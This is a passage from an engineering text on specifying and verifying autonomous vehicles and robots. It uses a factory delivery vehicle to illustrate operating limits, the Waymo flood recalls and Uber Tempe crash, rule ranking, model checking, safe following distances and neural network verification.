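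The picture of areas can mislead because situations don't all matter equally and the areas can change. One daily situation at the loading bay may matter more than a hundred rare ones. If the factory repaints its floor with a glossy coating, some situations may move from safe to unsafe without any change to the vehicle.

### Looking for situations the team missed

Marron and colleagues suggest several ways to search. Besides studying documents and talking to experts, developers can imagine the system in a related but harsher setting and apply the lessons to the intended one. For a car meant for a quiet suburb, they suggest a narrow alley in a medieval town packed with tourists, and for a hospital vehicle, a factory floor or yard. The delivery vehicle already works in a yard, so its team might imagine a street market, where people step backwards while talking and leave goods on the ground.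 Some of this also happens in a factory yard on the day of a staff party.

Developers can also challenge colleagues to make the system fail, study famous failures of similar systems, and look through simulation runs for patterns that nobody programmed. If a simulation looks too simple, they can ask what it leaves out. For example, if all the simulated pedestrians behave alike, it is useful to ask how the car should respond to a street juggler or a drunken brawl outside a bar, even if the simulator cannot show either.

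Marron and colleagues also suggest imagining that you are drafting a legal contract about the system's behaviour. Lawyers can't list every future dispute, so they choose terms broad enough to cover cases they haven't thought of. A clause for the delivery vehicle might forbid it to enter "any surface that it may be unable to leave", which covers deep water, wet concrete and an open inspection pit. Designers would then have to work out how the vehicle could recognise such a surface. Marron and colleagues offer these techniques as advice and don't measure how many situations each one helps identify.

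Marron and Harel returned to the problem in October 2026, in *Toward Methods and Tools for Critical Examination of Disparate Systems*, which proposes that engineers look for faults in other people's systems by watching videos of them. Engineers are freer to criticise a machine they didn't build, and they can replay a video to catch simultaneous events they missed. In the six-step method, engineers select videos of related systems, choose human and AI examiners, and have each examiner list problems and questions. They then compare the lists, paying special attention to points that only one examiner raised, repeat the examination if useful, and apply the results to their own system.

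In one video, a humanoid robot in an industrial setting started shaking and fell. Students suggested that it could have paused if it had detected the shaking. A language model gave a more precise cause, that the robot had attempted two incompatible tasks at once. A model also generated the question of whether the robot checked that a valve had closed or only made the motion of closing it. For delivery drones, model-generated questions included how anyone would know that the drop area was dry and that the package had stayed there, and one package did roll downhill. For the delivery vehicle, these questions expose the easily overlooked assumption that a package stays where the vehicle puts it.

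The evidence is preliminary. The researchers examined several videos and compared their results with those of ChatGPT 6 and Claude Opus 5.5. The models typically raised 10 to 20 points per examination, all of which the researchers judged relevant. The models missed some brief events because they sampled the video at fixed intervals, such as once a second, and people sometimes noticed things the models did not. When the models examined a video again with a set of written guidelines, they found additional points. The guidelines may not be the reason, because the second prompt asked only for new or refined points, and a second look without guidelines might also have produced some. Nobody has yet measured whether the method improves a real project, though the researchers plan to.

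A team that uses it will also have to choose which questions to pursue. Thirty videos with twenty relevant questions each produce 600 questions, and some of them may not be worth a week of work.

### The flooded-road recall of 2026

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going, according to the company's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the flood swept the car into a creek.

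The car had a representation of floodwater and apparently matched the water to it correctly, so the water was not unexpected by Marron and colleagues' definition. The response was wrong because, in STPA terms, the software failed to give a stop command when the situation required one. Flooded roads were also a known hazard for the company. Government Technology mentions Waymo cars that got stuck in floodwater in Phoenix with passengers on board, and KEDT's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) describes another car stranded in San Antonio earlier in April. It is unclear, however, whether Waymo knew that its software might slow without stopping on faster roads.

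On the same day, Waymo restricted its service, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. On 24 April its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of its driving system. Waymo owned all of them and had already applied the interim remedy to every one. On 11 May the regulator, NHTSA, wrote in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that the final remedy was still under development and that Waymo had to submit an amended report describing it.

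The interim remedy made cars less likely to encounter floods, provided that Waymo knew when and where to expect them. It might well have helped on 20 April, when two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. On 20 May, another empty car drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. The flooding began before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood alert. Waymo used such alerts as one of several inputs, but its new limits still did not keep the car away from the flood.

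The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a journalist's ride in another Waymo car during the same storm. The car got stuck three times, and a customer service agent had to reverse it twice. Her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. The newspaper asked Waymo how a car would respond to a flood without bad weather, such as one from a burst water main, but Waymo did not answer. A limit on weather cannot cover a burst main, because the danger is water on the road, and rain is only its usual cause.

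Waymo halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, while San Antonio had been without service since April. Service resumed for riders in San Antonio in September, after the company adjusted its weather alerts and updated the software to detect floodwater better, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. One Waymo car blocked a flooded intersection, another stood disabled in a flooded part of a main road, and the company suspended service that morning, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Five days later it paused service again, before forecast storms arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

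### What narrower limits buy and cost

The main benefit of narrowing the limits is speed. Waymo changed the limits for its whole fleet in a day, whereas a change to the driving software would have needed development and testing. NHTSA recorded that Waymo also restricted freeway driving while it worked on software to fix a second defect, in which its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. Narrower limits also make analysis easier, because a team that excludes icy roads has fewer stopping distances to prove.

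Operating limits only help if someone notices in time that conditions have crossed them. A car may start on a dry road and be surrounded by water ten minutes later, so it needs a safe response even to conditions its limits exclude. Stopping isn't always safe. In early May, witnesses in Austin saw a Waymo car block traffic at water that human drivers in the next lane crossed without trouble, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*.

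Withdrawing a whole fleet also needs a plan. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo told its cars to pull over, then brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. Waymo conceded in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it was changing a strategy that had worked in smaller outages. The record for a fleet should therefore include how many vehicles may need to stop at once.

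The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Transport Topics that pausing was the responsible choice in the short term. In the long term, he said, "you can't have a robotaxi service that can't function in inclement weather", because everyone else still has to function in it. He also thought Waymo needed more data on flooded roads, probably from a lot of driving, some of it supervised. Cars that stay in the depot whenever it rains hard will not collect that data, so a company that relies on narrow limits needs another way to get it.

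The delivery vehicle's team faces the same choice over ice. If the yard is icy on 20 of 250 working days, the surface limit could keep the vehicle out of service on up to 8% of working days. The factory will still need its packages, and someone will probably carry them across the ice on foot. The team should compare the risk of the vehicle sliding at 1 metre per second with the risk of that worker falling, and it may find that fitting winter tyres is better than either option.

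## Specifying behaviour for situations nobody listed

Even on a dry day, inside its operating limits, the delivery vehicle will meet things its specification does not mention. The team cannot list them, but it can write the specification broadly enough to apply to them, although this is hard even for a simple job.

### Cleaning a floor

Harel and colleagues imagine an employer who wants to fully automate floor cleaning for the first time. The developers could specify actions (where and how to sweep), objects (which kinds of dirt to remove, and from where) or results (how the floor should look afterwards). Each choice leaves gaps. A robot that follows a list of actions may sweep through spilt paint and spread it. One that works from a list of dirt may throw away an earring, and one given only the desired result may push everything under a cupboard. The developers also have to say when the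 robot may move a chair or unplug a lamp, and how much risk of breaking something is acceptable. A human cleaner rarely gets any of this in writing, because the employer relies on the cleaner's common sense.

Some requirements are difficult to define. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* gives the example of being polite and letting people pass "when culturally appropriate". Even its other example, avoiding collisions with pedestrians, requires deciding whether a pedestrian walking into a parked vehicle counts as a collision.

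Conflicts between goals are hard to resolve in advance because the right answer depends on the circumstances. Ten goals form 45 pairs, and any pair may conflict. Whether an urgent delivery justifies running a stop sign depends on what is in the package, who is nearby and who will be liable.

### General rules with separate definitions

Marron and colleagues propose concrete rules that use abstract concepts, such as "When sensing danger, get away" and "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Separate definitions for each machine specify which sensor readings count as danger or as not understood, and what the machine does in response. On a motorway, slowing down may mean driving at a lower speed, but for the delivery vehicle it may mean stopping at once. To get away from danger, a car in a city street could make a U-turn, while the delivery vehicle could reverse. The paper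 illustrates this with a television picture from Japan in 2011, in which motorists turn round in front of a tsunami wave. They probably had no specific plan for a wave on the road, but a general rule about danger was enough.

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) turns general advice from the UK Highway Code into a formula. The Code advises drivers to leave enough room to stop and to allow for the conditions. The formula multiplies a base stopping distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, the road and the vehicle. If the base distance is 20 metres, a wet road doubles it and fog multiplies it by 1.5, the formula gives 40 metres, whereas multiplying by both factors would give 60. The formula therefore treats fog on a wet road as no worse than a wet road alone. That is debatable, but a reviewer can see the choice in the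 formula and object to it.

When a rule contains an undefined term, the rule's wording may decide what the system does. In *REAL* (2023), researchers instructed a language model that was flying a drone to make an emergency landing if problems persisted. The model was less inclined to land without this instruction, and more likely to land immediately when the instruction was exaggerated, for example by writing "MUST" in capitals. The researchers suggest that wording could be used to set how much risk a system takes. For a safety rule, though, it would be better to define "persist" as a number of seconds than to rely on emphasis.

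### Responsibilities that outlast a goal

A goal such as "deliver the package to bay 4 by noon" is useless once bay 4 has closed. Marron and colleagues suggest that a system should also have responsibilities, which still apply after a goal has failed. For example, an autonomous taxi might break down while taking a passenger across a foreign city. If its only goal were to complete the trip, it would cancel and leave the passenger at the roadside. If it were also responsible for the passenger's safety, it would call another taxi or take them to a railway station.

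Someone has to decide in advance who holds each responsibility. Responsibility for getting an executive from the airport to an important meeting could lie with the taxi, the taxi company, the executive or the employer. If the taxi fails, someone also has to decide whether to send another car or hold the meeting by telephone. Marron and colleagues think formal methods might help find responsibilities that nobody holds.

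Responsibilities also need an end, which the paper does not discuss. A taxi that stayed responsible for its passengers indefinitely might not let one out on a street it rated as unsafe. The delivery vehicle's team could specify that the vehicle is responsible for a package until a named person or another machine has accepted it. Under that rule, if bay 4 is closed, the vehicle has to keep the package dry and tell someone where it is.

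### Describing things by their properties

General rules are of little use if the system discards whatever it cannot identify. The system can instead describe things by their properties, an idea that comes from Jeffrey Parsons and Yair Wand's *Emancipating Instances from the Tyranny of Classes in Information Modeling* (2000). Parsons and Wand criticised databases built around fixed classes such as "customer" or "supplier", and proposed defining classes by properties too, separately from the objects, so that a system can record an object before anyone knows what it is.

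Marron and colleagues apply the idea to a class of dangerous species, which they define as any living thing with big eyes, big teeth or the ability to crawl. A system that detects a living thing crawling can treat it as dangerous without identifying it as a snake. A crawling baby also meets this definition, which does no harm if the system responds by stopping, but would if it responded by chasing the animal away. The development team therefore has to choose the properties with a particular response in mind. For the delivery vehicle, "anything that can move by itself" is a useful class because it covers a lifting machine invented after the team finished its work.

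### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the software had recorded, and the table gives the main steps from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

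| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
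| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her early enough, but whenever the software changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It therefore processed a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects and predicted that none of them would cross. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only while it kept classifying the object as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. This failure to match her to a known concept is case (b) of Marron and colleagues' definition.

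When Uber's software finally detected the coming collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned about false alarms, and wanted to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. The design also ruled out emergency braking when it could not prevent a collision, only make it less severe. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit the pedestrian.

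Classification was only part of the cause. The NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact.

A general rule might also have helped, such as treating an object near the road as "not understood" if its classification changes twice within two seconds. This rule would have applied 4.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 80 metres away. The system limited braking to 7 m/s² and its increase to 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 20 metres per second stops in about 42 metres. This calculation benefits from hindsight and does not show how often the same rule would have made the car brake for a harmless bush.

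Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

### Ranking rules that conflict

A vehicle that recognises its situation correctly may still have to break one of two rules, and it needs a way to choose between them. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that assigns a number to every possible outcome. The number is zero if the outcome complies, and it grows with the severity of the violation. For a rule against hitting people, the number can be the kinetic energy transferred to human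 bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision will at least brake. A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority, which may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Outcome *x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less.

In one example, a car meets an obstacle in its lane and has four possible paths. Path *a* is the shortest and path *d* is the longest. A 1 marks a violation.

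| Path | Blocked | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: stay behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *b*: squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *c*: swerve around it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *d*: swerve more widely | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the rule against being blocked ranks highest, path length ranks lowest, and the other two rules fall between them, with no order specified between those two. The other three paths then beat *a*, and *c* beats *d* because it is shorter. The rulebook does not rank *b* against *c*, so the developers may pick either. Ranking lane keeping above clearance would make *b* the winner, while the reverse order would favour *c*.

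Designers can rank a system's objectives instead of deciding separately how to resolve each possible conflict. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) formalises 19 driving objectives, which form 171 pairs. It lets priorities vary with context and reports that its rulebooks agreed well with human judgements of driving. Its examples show why context matters. A Waymo car left its lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it, which few people would criticise. A Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which the paper interprets as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. The way violations are measured can also change the result. If a clearance rule counts only the worst moment of a trip, it favours a drive with many slightly close passes over one with a single very close pass. If it adds up all the violations, it may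 favour the drive with the single very close pass.

A fixed list of priorities can produce odd results in unusual cases. *DriveCombo* (2026), a set of test questions about traffic rules, ranks pedestrian safety first, then making way for emergency vehicles, then instructions from people at the scene. Traffic signs come fifth and emergency exceptions come last. A vehicle that applied this list literally could never run a stop sign in an emergency, even in an empty yard.

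Ranking also takes a lot of computation, because strict priority means solving one optimisation problem for each level, several times a second. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) instead solves a single problem in which violations of safety rules carry far larger penalties than violations of comfort rules. In 150 simulated traffic scenarios, the controller typically took 28 milliseconds to choose a plan, and it recorded how far each plan departed from each rule. But these penalties favour the ranking without guaranteeing it, so a large enough gain in efficiency can outweigh a small loss of safety. Because the penalty grows with the square of the violation, a violation a tenth as large incurs a hundredth of the penalty, and very small ones incur almost none. The controller kept to the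 speed limit 2.3 percentage points less often than a replay of the human drivers did.

### Requirements with a stated tolerance

Some conflicts disappear if a requirement allows some slack. *RELAX* (2009), by Jon Whittle and colleagues, presents a requirements language for this purpose. The language separates requirements that must always hold from those that the system may relax when conditions are bad. The second kind use phrases such as "as early as possible", "as many as possible" or "as close as possible to" a value. Each relaxed requirement also records which features of the environment are uncertain, what the system can observe, and how the observations relate to those features. This information resembles the assumption and observation columns of the delivery vehicle's record of operating limits.

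Phrases such as "as early as possible" have a mathematical meaning based on fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Suppose the vehicle must report its position as early as possible after each stop. The team might give an immediate report the value 1 and a report after 60 seconds the value 0, with a straight line between them. A report after 15 seconds then satisfies the requirement to degree 0.75. The team must choose the 60 seconds itself, and unless it also sets a minimum acceptable degree, a tester could never say that the vehicle had failed. Some requirements, such as "The vehicle must not hit anyone", should never be relaxed. Letting a system change its requirements during operation raises further problems, which fall under adaptation.

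### Rules that request, wait for and block events

In scenario-based programming, developers write each rule as a small independent program. Harel, Marron and Weiss describe one version in *Behavioral Programming* (2012). In each cycle, every rule lists any events it requests, waits for or blocks. The controller selects an event that at least one rule requests and no rule blocks. Every rule that requested or was waiting for that event then moves to its next step.

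The main benefit is that developers can often add a rule without editing the old ones. A new rule that blocks "drive on" during a fire drill works even if the author of the delivery rule never thought of fire drills. The drawback is that nobody has written down the combined behaviour, and two sensible rules may together block every action.

### An unknown object blocks the route

We can now combine these methods. The delivery vehicle is driving at 2 metres per second along a narrow lane when a grey shape, 1.5 metres wide and 60 centimetres high, appears 8 metres ahead and fills the lane. The team has written five rules:

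- **Deliver:** request "drive on" until someone has accepted the package.
- **Not understood:** while an object in the path is not understood, request "stop" and block "drive on".
- **Investigate:** after stopping, request "look from another angle", "check the yard recording" and "prod gently", in that order.
- **Protect people:** block "prod gently" while the object could hide a person.
- **Look after the package:** after three minutes without progress, request "try another route", then "call the supervisor".

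An object is "not understood" if, after one second, it fits no known class and its measured properties do not show that it is safe to push. It "could hide a person" if it is more than 40 centimetres high and the vehicle has no record of how it got there. It is "safe to push" if it is not alive, could not hide a person and moves under a force of 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a litre of water.

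| Distance or time | What the vehicle observes | What the rules do |
|---|---|---|
| 6 metres away | The shape has fitted no class for one second | "Drive on" is blocked; the vehicle stops 4 metres short |
| 20 seconds after stopping | From a raised camera, one edge flutters | Still not understood; "prod gently" stays blocked |
| 60 seconds | The yard recording shows wind blowing an empty sheet from the bins | The object cannot hide a person, so "prod gently" is free |
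| 90 seconds | The shape slides under a force of 3 newtons | It is safe to push; the vehicle moves it aside and drives on |

The vehicle never identifies the shape as a dust cover from a new machine, but the measured properties are enough for the decision. If the recording had been unavailable, prodding would have stayed blocked, and after three minutes the vehicle would have looked for another route.

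Now the factory's fire officer points out that the lane is a fire route and adds a rule. After 30 seconds of standing there, the vehicle must request "reverse to the bay" and block everything else. This conflicts with the investigation, which takes 90 seconds. On most days the vehicle would reverse and take another route. But suppose a worker with a trolley is standing behind it. The team has also extended **Protect people** to block reversing towards anyone. Every requested event is now blocked, so the program halts and the vehicle stays exactly where the fire officer doesn't want it. (A proof tool could search the rules for such deadlocks in advance.)

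The team lets the vehicle compare outcomes when its rules conflict. The vehicle ranks danger to people as most important, followed by time beyond 30 seconds on the fire route, and then delay to the delivery.

| Option | Danger to a person | Seconds over the limit | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive over the object at once | Possible | 0 | None |
| Reverse with the worker behind | Possible | 0 | 6 minutes |
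| Stay and investigate | None | 60 | 90 seconds |
| Ask the worker to move, then reverse | None | 10 | 6 minutes |

The vehicle asks the worker to move. If the worker doesn't react, the vehicle stays and continues the investigation, which is now the best option left.

The new rule may also change decisions that had nothing to do with unknown objects. Censi and colleagues point out that adding a rule is generally guaranteed to preserve the existing order of preferences only if the new rule ranks below all the others. But if the fire rule ranked last, avoiding any delay would take priority over it, and it would have almost no effect. Ranked second, it makes the vehicle reverse away from a visitor on crutches who needs 45 seconds to cross the lane, whereas before the vehicle would wait. The team might allow a longer limit when no alarm is sounding, but it will only think of this if it reruns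 its old test cases after adding the rule.

### Recognising danger

A critic can object that a rule such as "When sensing danger, get away" is easy to write but still requires the vehicle to recognise danger, and the team may be no better at defining danger than at listing dangerous situations. Harel and colleagues accept part of this objection when they call deciding which situation applies a design challenge in itself.

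*AIR* (2026) reports that some of the safety rules GPT-5 wrote for AI agents were too closely fitted to the examples it had received, while others were so abstract that they had little connection to a concrete risk. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a language model wrote a driving rule that stopped the vehicle suddenly whenever it detected an obstacle within five metres. The trigger is clear, but a car that followed this rule could hardly drive past a row of parked cars.

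A vehicle can detect that its interpretation is unsettled without recognising every danger. In Tempe, the software recorded the changing classifications but was not designed to slow the vehicle in response. Many rules can also share one definition of "not understood", so the team can test and improve it in one place.

How well this works depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Suppose the delivery vehicle meets 200 objects a day, of which one in a thousand is unfamiliar. If its test flags 95% of the unfamiliar objects and 2% of the familiar ones, it will stop unnecessarily about four times a day and correctly about once every five days. At two minutes per stop, the factory loses eight minutes a day, which is probably acceptable. On a motorway, four sudden stops a day would be a serious hazard, so a car there needs a gentler response or a much better test.

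A rule for situations the vehicle classes as "not understood" does not cover confident mistakes. If the vehicle takes a mirrored sheet for open ground, the rule never applies and the vehicle drives into the sheet. More general wording will not fix this. The vehicle also needs a sensor that does not depend on the cameras, such as a bumper that stops the motor on contact.

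## Proving properties and stating what the proofs assume

The team found the deadlock in the delivery vehicle's rules only because somebody thought of a worker with a trolley. A proof tool can search for such cases automatically and can sometimes prove that none are left. But any proof is about a mathematical model of the vehicle and the yard, so it applies to the real ones only while the model's assumptions hold.

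### Model checking

A model checker takes a model and a property as inputs. The model lists the states a system can be in and the steps between them. The property is usually written in a temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The tool starts from the initial states, adds every state that one step can reach, and repeats this until it finds nothing new. It then either confirms that the property holds in the model or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that violates the property.

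A model of the vehicle's rules might record its mode (driving, stopped, investigating or reversing), the status of the object ahead (none, not understood or safe to push), whether a worker is behind, and a timer from 0 to 180 seconds. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 181 = 4,344 states, which a laptop can search almost instantly. A check that at least one requested event is always unblocked would fail, and the tool would return the sequence that leads to deadlock, in which an object appears, the vehicle stops, 30 seconds pass, and a worker walks up behind.

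Suppose the team fixes this by letting the vehicle ask the worker to move, and then checks whether the vehicle always eventually leaves the fire route. The tool returns another counterexample, in which the worker never moves. The property holds only if the team assumes that anyone behind the vehicle eventually walks away. Once that assumption is written down, the fire officer can point out that "eventually" sets no time limit.

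Model checking works well on decision rules. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes its use on the rules that select behaviours for the Care-O-bot, a household robot in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire. Model checking works poorly when the model includes many independent things. If the team adds six people to the model, each in any of 100 squares of the yard, the number of states grows by a factor of 100⁶, or a trillion. At a million states per second, the search would take about 138 years. Better tools handle large groups of similar states together. Engineers can also leave out details that don't affect the property, but they have to judge which details those are.

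### Theorem proving and the safe following distance

With a theorem prover, an engineer describes the system and the property in logic and supplies the main steps of the argument, and the tool checks them or fills in the gaps. The proof covers infinitely many cases at once, such as every possible speed, so the tool doesn't have to go through states one by one. The main constraint is usually skilled labour. For a program with loops, the engineer has to find invariants, statements that remain true on every pass through the loop. This often takes an experienced user, as Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) note in *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*.

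A well-known example of such a result is the safe following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. One car follows another in the same lane. The rear car travels at speed *v* and the front car at *u*. The front car suddenly brakes at no more than *c*. The rear car takes a time *ρ* to respond, during which it may even accelerate at up to *a*, and then brakes at no less than *b*. The rear car will not hit the front one if the gap at the start is at least

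*d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2c)*

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.4 metres while responding and reaches 21.5 m/s. It then needs 57.8 metres to stop, while the front car needs 25, so the safe gap is about 43 metres.

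If the front car hits a fallen tree and stops instantly, it no longer covers those 25 metres, so the rear car would have needed a gap of about 68 metres. If the rear car was 43 metres behind and brakes at 4 m/s², it hits the wreck at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. The proof is still correct, because it covers only front cars that brake at 8 m/s² or less. On a dry road, the rear car may brake much harder than the guaranteed 4 m/s², and at 7.1 m/s² it would stop in time.

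Always keeping 68 metres would remove the assumption about the front car's brakes, but it would reduce the number of cars a lane can carry at 20 m/s from about 1,500 an hour with 43-metre gaps to about 1,000, assuming cars 4.5 metres long. Drivers in the next lane would also tend to move into the longer gaps. Most people would accept the shorter distance, but a regulator should know that what the rule calls "safe" does not cover the case of the tree.

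### Synthesising a controller from its specification

Engineers can have a tool construct a controller from the specification instead of writing one and then checking it. They list the inputs that the environment controls and the outputs that the system controls, and state in temporal logic how these must relate. The tool treats this as a game in which the environment chooses inputs to break the specification. It returns either a finite-state machine that satisfies the specification for every sequence of inputs or the result "unrealisable", which means that no controller can do so.

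For the delivery vehicle, "always eventually leave the fire route" and "never reverse towards a person" are unrealisable together if the other exit is blocked, because a person can stand behind the vehicle forever. It is useful to learn this before anyone writes code. Adding the assumption that people eventually move makes the specification realisable, but the vehicle then has to follow both rules only if people do move. A controller could therefore satisfy the specification by boxing a person in so that they can't move. Engineers have to check for such solutions or forbid them.

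In the worst case, the difficulty of synthesis from temporal logic grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification, but many practical specifications are easier. The main competition, SYNTCOMP, used 1,586 specifications in 2025 and allowed 60 minutes and 160 gigabytes of memory for each. According to *Natural Synthesis* (2026), the winning tool, ltlsynt, solved 1,297, or 82%, and the runner-up solved 1,295. These benchmark results don't show how well the tools would handle a full specification of driving.

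Researchers are also trying language models for this task. *Natural Synthesis* has a reasoning model write the controller in a hardware description language. A model checker tests each attempt and returns any error for the model to use in the next one. The language model doesn't need to be reliable, because nobody has to trust a controller that hasn't passed the check. The check still needs care. For example, *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026) had to guard against solutions that satisfied the formulas trivially by deadlocking.

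### Verifying a neural network

To prove a property of a trained network, an engineer gives a verification tool the network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The set is often all the images that can be made by slightly changing the pixels of one image, and the condition is that the network's answer stays the same. The tool proves that the condition holds for the whole set, finds an input that breaks it, or runs out of time without an answer.

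Most leading tools calculate bounds layer by layer and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. Take a network with one input *x* between −1 and 1 and two neurons. One outputs *x* if it is positive and otherwise 0, the other does the same for −*x*, and the network adds the two. Suppose we want to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so simple bounds allow a sum of up to 2, and the proof fails. If we split the inputs at zero, one neuron is off (outputs 0) in each half and the sum is at most 1, so the proof succeeds. A network with *n* neurons that could be on or off may need up to 2ⁿ such cases, which is why much of the work on these tools goes into tightening the bounds.

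The yearly Verification of Neural Networks Competition measures progress. In 2025, seven tools finished, and the regular track had 16 sets of problems, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 sets, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN won both times. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of 3,373 regular-track problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

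Nearly a third of the problems behind the 94% success rate concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. A new set covers harder problems. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers specifically to be easy to certify, then gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 test problems. The tool ran out of time on 5% of them, and on 14% for one network. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, one network classified 84% of the images correctly, but the tool could certify only 66% against changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range per pixel. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, it could certify 35%.

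The number of parameters matters less than the size of the input set. The 2026 networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. Tools can sometimes cover every state of a small control system, and one set of problems requires this for systems with two to six state variables. Images have thousands of inputs, so the input sets have to be tiny. In a set of problems about cameras on indoor robots, the permitted camera movements include rotations of 0.00025 degrees and shifts of a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance the delivery vehicle travels in a few microseconds.

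The verdicts can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The organisers usually don't know the right answer beforehand, so they count a claimed proof as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Many tools also reason about exact real numbers, while the network runs on rounded ones, so an input very close to the boundary may fall on different sides of it on different computers. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to supply proofs that a separate program could check.

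Even a perfect tool can only prove a property that someone has specified. Nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a person, so the team can't use a tool to prove that the cameras recognise people. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* calls for new specification languages for perception, including ones that can express reliability as a probability on data similar to the training data.

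### Joining proofs about components

No single method suits the whole vehicle, so engineers prove what they can about each component and then combine the results using assume-guarantee reasoning. Each component gets a contract that states what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. The components are compatible if each guarantee is at least as strong as the assumption that relies on it.

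| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | At least 20 lux, no low sun | Report a person from 5 m |
| Brakes | Paved, ice-free surface | Slow the vehicle by at least 1.6 m/s every second |
| Driving agent | A report from at least 4.875 m; the brakes' guarantee; nobody faster than 1.5 m/s | The vehicle stops before it reaches the person |

The 4.875 metres come from the stopping formula in the record of operating limits. The camera contract guarantees 5 metres, which is enough if measured from the front bumper. But if the cameras sit 20 centimetres behind the bumper and measure from the lens, the guarantee covers only 4.8 metres from the bumper, which is 7.5 centimetres too little. Each supplier could test its own component for months without noticing this, but comparing the two contracts reveals it immediately, provided both state where they measure from.

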